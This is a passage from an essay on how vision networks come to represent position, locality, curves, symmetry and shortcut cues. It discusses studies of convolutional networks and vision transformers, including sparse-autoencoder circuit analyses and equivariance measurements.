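A more selective test would change only the position signal. Researchers could identify the activity that distinguishes the left of a plain image from its centre, add it to the units that respond to an object in the centre, and check whether the network treats the object as if it were on the left. If it did, those activations would meet Harding's criterion for misrepresenting position.

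Many convolutional networks average each feature map over all positions before classifying an image. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives this step because the network encodes it in which feature maps are active. For example, one map might respond to wheels only near the left border and another only near the right. Averaging discards where in each map the response occurred, but a high average in the first map still indicates a wheel on the left.

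Zero padding also shows why inferring content from the form of a constraint is risky. We can explain the effect of a border of zeros without attributing to the network an assumption that the world beyond the photograph is blank, even though the border looks like one. Any useful content concerns where things are in the image, and it belongs to activations that padding and training produce together. On Shea's account, those activations could acquire the function of tracking position if training preserved them because they tracked it, even though engineers introduced the padding for a different purpose.

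### Local attention and the amount of training data

The architecture of a vision transformer does not force its early layers to combine neighbouring patches. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) tested whether these layers learn to do so. For each attention head, they computed the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the patch itself, 20% to a patch 16 pixels away and 10% to a patch 160 pixels away, the average distance is 0 + 3.2 + 16 = 19.2 pixels.

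"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" (Raghu et al., 2021) reports that large transformers trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, had both local and long-range attention heads in their lowest layers and only long-range heads in their highest layers. Networks of the same design trained on ImageNet alone did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers, and they performed much worse.

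In the networks with local heads, those heads' outputs also resembled the early layers of a ResNet more than the long-range heads' outputs did. These transformers had thus learned something like the local processing that engineers build into convolutional networks.

The two sets of networks had the same architecture, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Neighbouring pixels are closely related in both collections, so the likelier explanation is that a large transformer needs many images to learn this regularity, not that photographs in the larger collection are more local. Its weights then reflect the amount of training as well as the structure of photographs, as do the sensitivities that Benjamin and colleagues studied.

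Raghu's result seems to conflict with the finding of d'Ascoli and colleagues that an ordinary transformer became more local early in its training on ImageNet. The two studies used transformers of very different sizes and different training recipes, which may explain the disagreement. If so, whether a network learns locality depends on its size and training recipe as well as its data, and no single experiment shows whether training on photographs produces locality.

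Raghu and colleagues suggest that local processing in early layers is important for good performance. Their comparison does not establish this, because the additional images could have separately improved performance and encouraged local attention. To test the link directly, researchers would have to force some heads to attend locally and measure the effect, as others have done with image generators.

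### Features inside a transformer

An average distance shows where a head gathers information, but not what information it gathers. More recent studies use sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into simpler parts. Let x be the list of activations for one patch. A common type of sparse autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), and then x̂ = W₂z + b.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers in its input and sets the others to zero. The autoencoder therefore represents each patch with only a few active entries, called features, from a much longer list. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then look at the images that activate each feature most and try to describe what those images have in common.

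*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied this method to three transformers: one trained on labelled photographs; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which learned without labels. The researchers examined 200 features per layer, 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, 16 non-specialists rated the features easier to interpret than individual units at every layer.

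In the transformer trained on labelled photographs, early features mostly concerned colours and lines, and later ones parts of objects and whole objects. One first-layer feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fitted inside a single patch. Training had produced a corner detector, but the fixed grid of patches limited which corners it could detect. The architecture and the training data both shaped this feature, so it makes little sense to ask which of them supplied it.

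The same transformer had features that responded at particular positions, whatever the image showed. In early layers, some of these features were active along whole rows or columns of patches. Training must have produced this arrangement, since the original vision transformer's position embeddings start with no two-dimensional layout. In later layers, the features covered more diffuse regions. Together, the position features covered the entire image.

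An average over photographs leaves some doubt about what such a feature represents. A feature that is active along the top row could be responding to sky rather than to position. Plain images, like those Islam and colleagues gave their convolutional networks, would help to distinguish the two.

The researchers also estimated how features in one layer affect features in the next. For each feature, they multiplied its excess over its usual level by the estimated effect of a small change in that feature. In one example, features for narrow regions of the image fed into a feature for a broader region, which contributed to a feature for the left side of an object. Here, the network appears to use absolute position to determine an object's layout.

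Chains of this kind, called circuits, can account for much of what the transformer does. When the researchers kept only the features that their method selected, the circuits recovered 94.1% of the original score for the correct label, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Circuits of randomly chosen features recovered 30.2%. Circuits of selected features recovered 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP.

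These results are better evidence of use than a probe's score, because they come from removing parts of the network's activity. However, the circuits leave out the details of attention, the autoencoder does not reproduce the activations perfectly, and the number of features depends on the experimenter's settings.

### Curves and mirror images

Convolution guarantees equivariance only to shifts, so any equivariance to rotation or reflection must come from the values of the weights.

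A set of curve detectors can provide it. Suppose a network has eight detectors, each tuned to a curve that faces 45° further round than the last. A curve that matches the first detector might produce the responses

10, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4.

If the curve turns by 45°, the responses become

4, 10, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Turning the image by 45° shifts the same values along by one detector, so the set is equivariant to 45° rotations. In a convolutional network, researchers can check for this in the weights by seeing whether the filters that feed one detector are rotated copies of the filters that feed the next.

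*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found curve features in the second layer of a transformer and plotted their responses, which showed that each responded to curves at a particular angle and that together they covered the full circle. One feature for the upper half of a circle had a circuit much like those earlier researchers had found in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. In the first layer, features for colour contrast fed into a line detector, and in later layers lines combined into simple curves, then more complex ones.

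Convolutional networks and transformers start with very different restrictions, so a restriction found in only one of them is unlikely to have produced the curve detectors. Training probably produces a detector for each angle because photographs contain curves at every angle.

A network can learn detectors for curves at eight angles without representing the general fact that curves look alike at every angle. Each detector has its own weights, so damaging one would leave the others intact. The detectors therefore lack a common cause corresponding to the general fact, which Evans and Davies's test requires. An engineer could instead store one filter and have the network rotate it to make the other seven, so that changing the filter would change all eight detectors. As with shared weights in convolution, this built-in version comes closer to passing the test than the learned one, even though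 only the learned version got its symmetry from photographs.

An equivariance score can also be misleading on its own. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one on images of three-dimensional objects. In the first convolutional layer, the untrained network was more equivariant to reflection than the trained one. Its random filters had no strong orientation, so they responded similarly to an edge and its mirror image. Training gave the first layer oriented filters, which lowered its score.

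In deeper layers, the order reversed. The trained network became more equivariant to left–right reflection with each convolutional layer, while the untrained network became less so. The trained network was also more equivariant to left–right reflection than to up–down reflection, and least equivariant to a quarter turn. The gap between the two kinds of reflection was smaller in the untrained network.

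Training therefore seems to have given the network some of the symmetry of its images, since photographs show dogs facing left about as often as right, but rarely upside down. Benjamin and colleagues also flipped training photographs at random from left to right, as engineers often do, which makes the symmetry exact in the data and may have contributed to the network's symmetry. Researchers could measure this effect by training one network with flipped copies and another without.

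### Texture, shape and graffiti

The cases so far involve measurements inside the network. When researchers have only the network's answers, it is easier to attribute to it a preference it does not have. This can happen with preferences for texture over shape. Islam and colleagues noted in 2020 that the small windows of convolutional filters would seem to make networks rely more on texture and colour than on shape.

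One way to test whether a network relies on texture or shape is to show it images in which the two disagree, such as a teapot covered in tree bark. This shows which cue has more influence on the answer, but not how much the network relies on the other one. Suppose one network gives "bark" 3 points for the texture and "teapot" 2 points for the shape, while a second gives "bark" 3 points and ignores shape. Both will answer "bark" every time, so both will seem to rely only on texture. But if the experimenter blurs the surface until no texture remains, the first network still gives "teapot" 2 points and answers correctly, while the second can only guess.

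Removing one cue at a time measures reliance more directly, but it can alter other cues too. Blurring an image also softens the object's outline, and shuffling pieces of the image creates new edges. A drop in accuracy may reflect these side effects rather than the loss of the intended cue.

Researchers can remove a feature they have identified without changing the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* demonstrates this with freight cars, which often have graffiti on them in ImageNet photographs. In the transformer trained on labelled photographs, a graffiti feature contributed to a feature for freight cars, along with features for containers and wheels. The researchers found similar misleading features for seven object classes, each from a single image, and switched them off.

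They then tested how well the network distinguished pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the misleading cue. The score is the probability that the network ranks a picture of the object above a picture of the cue alone. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

The experiment supports the claim that the network used graffiti as evidence of a freight car. The graffiti feature is a good candidate for a representation of graffiti in the current image, because it responds to graffiti, affects later processing and could mistakenly respond to something else. But the regularity that freight cars often carry graffiti is a different content, which corresponds to the strength of the path from the graffiti feature to the freight car feature. Switching off the graffiti feature interrupts that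 path, so the result would be the same whether the path stores a general fact about freight cars or only makes the network more likely to answer "freight car" when graffiti is present.
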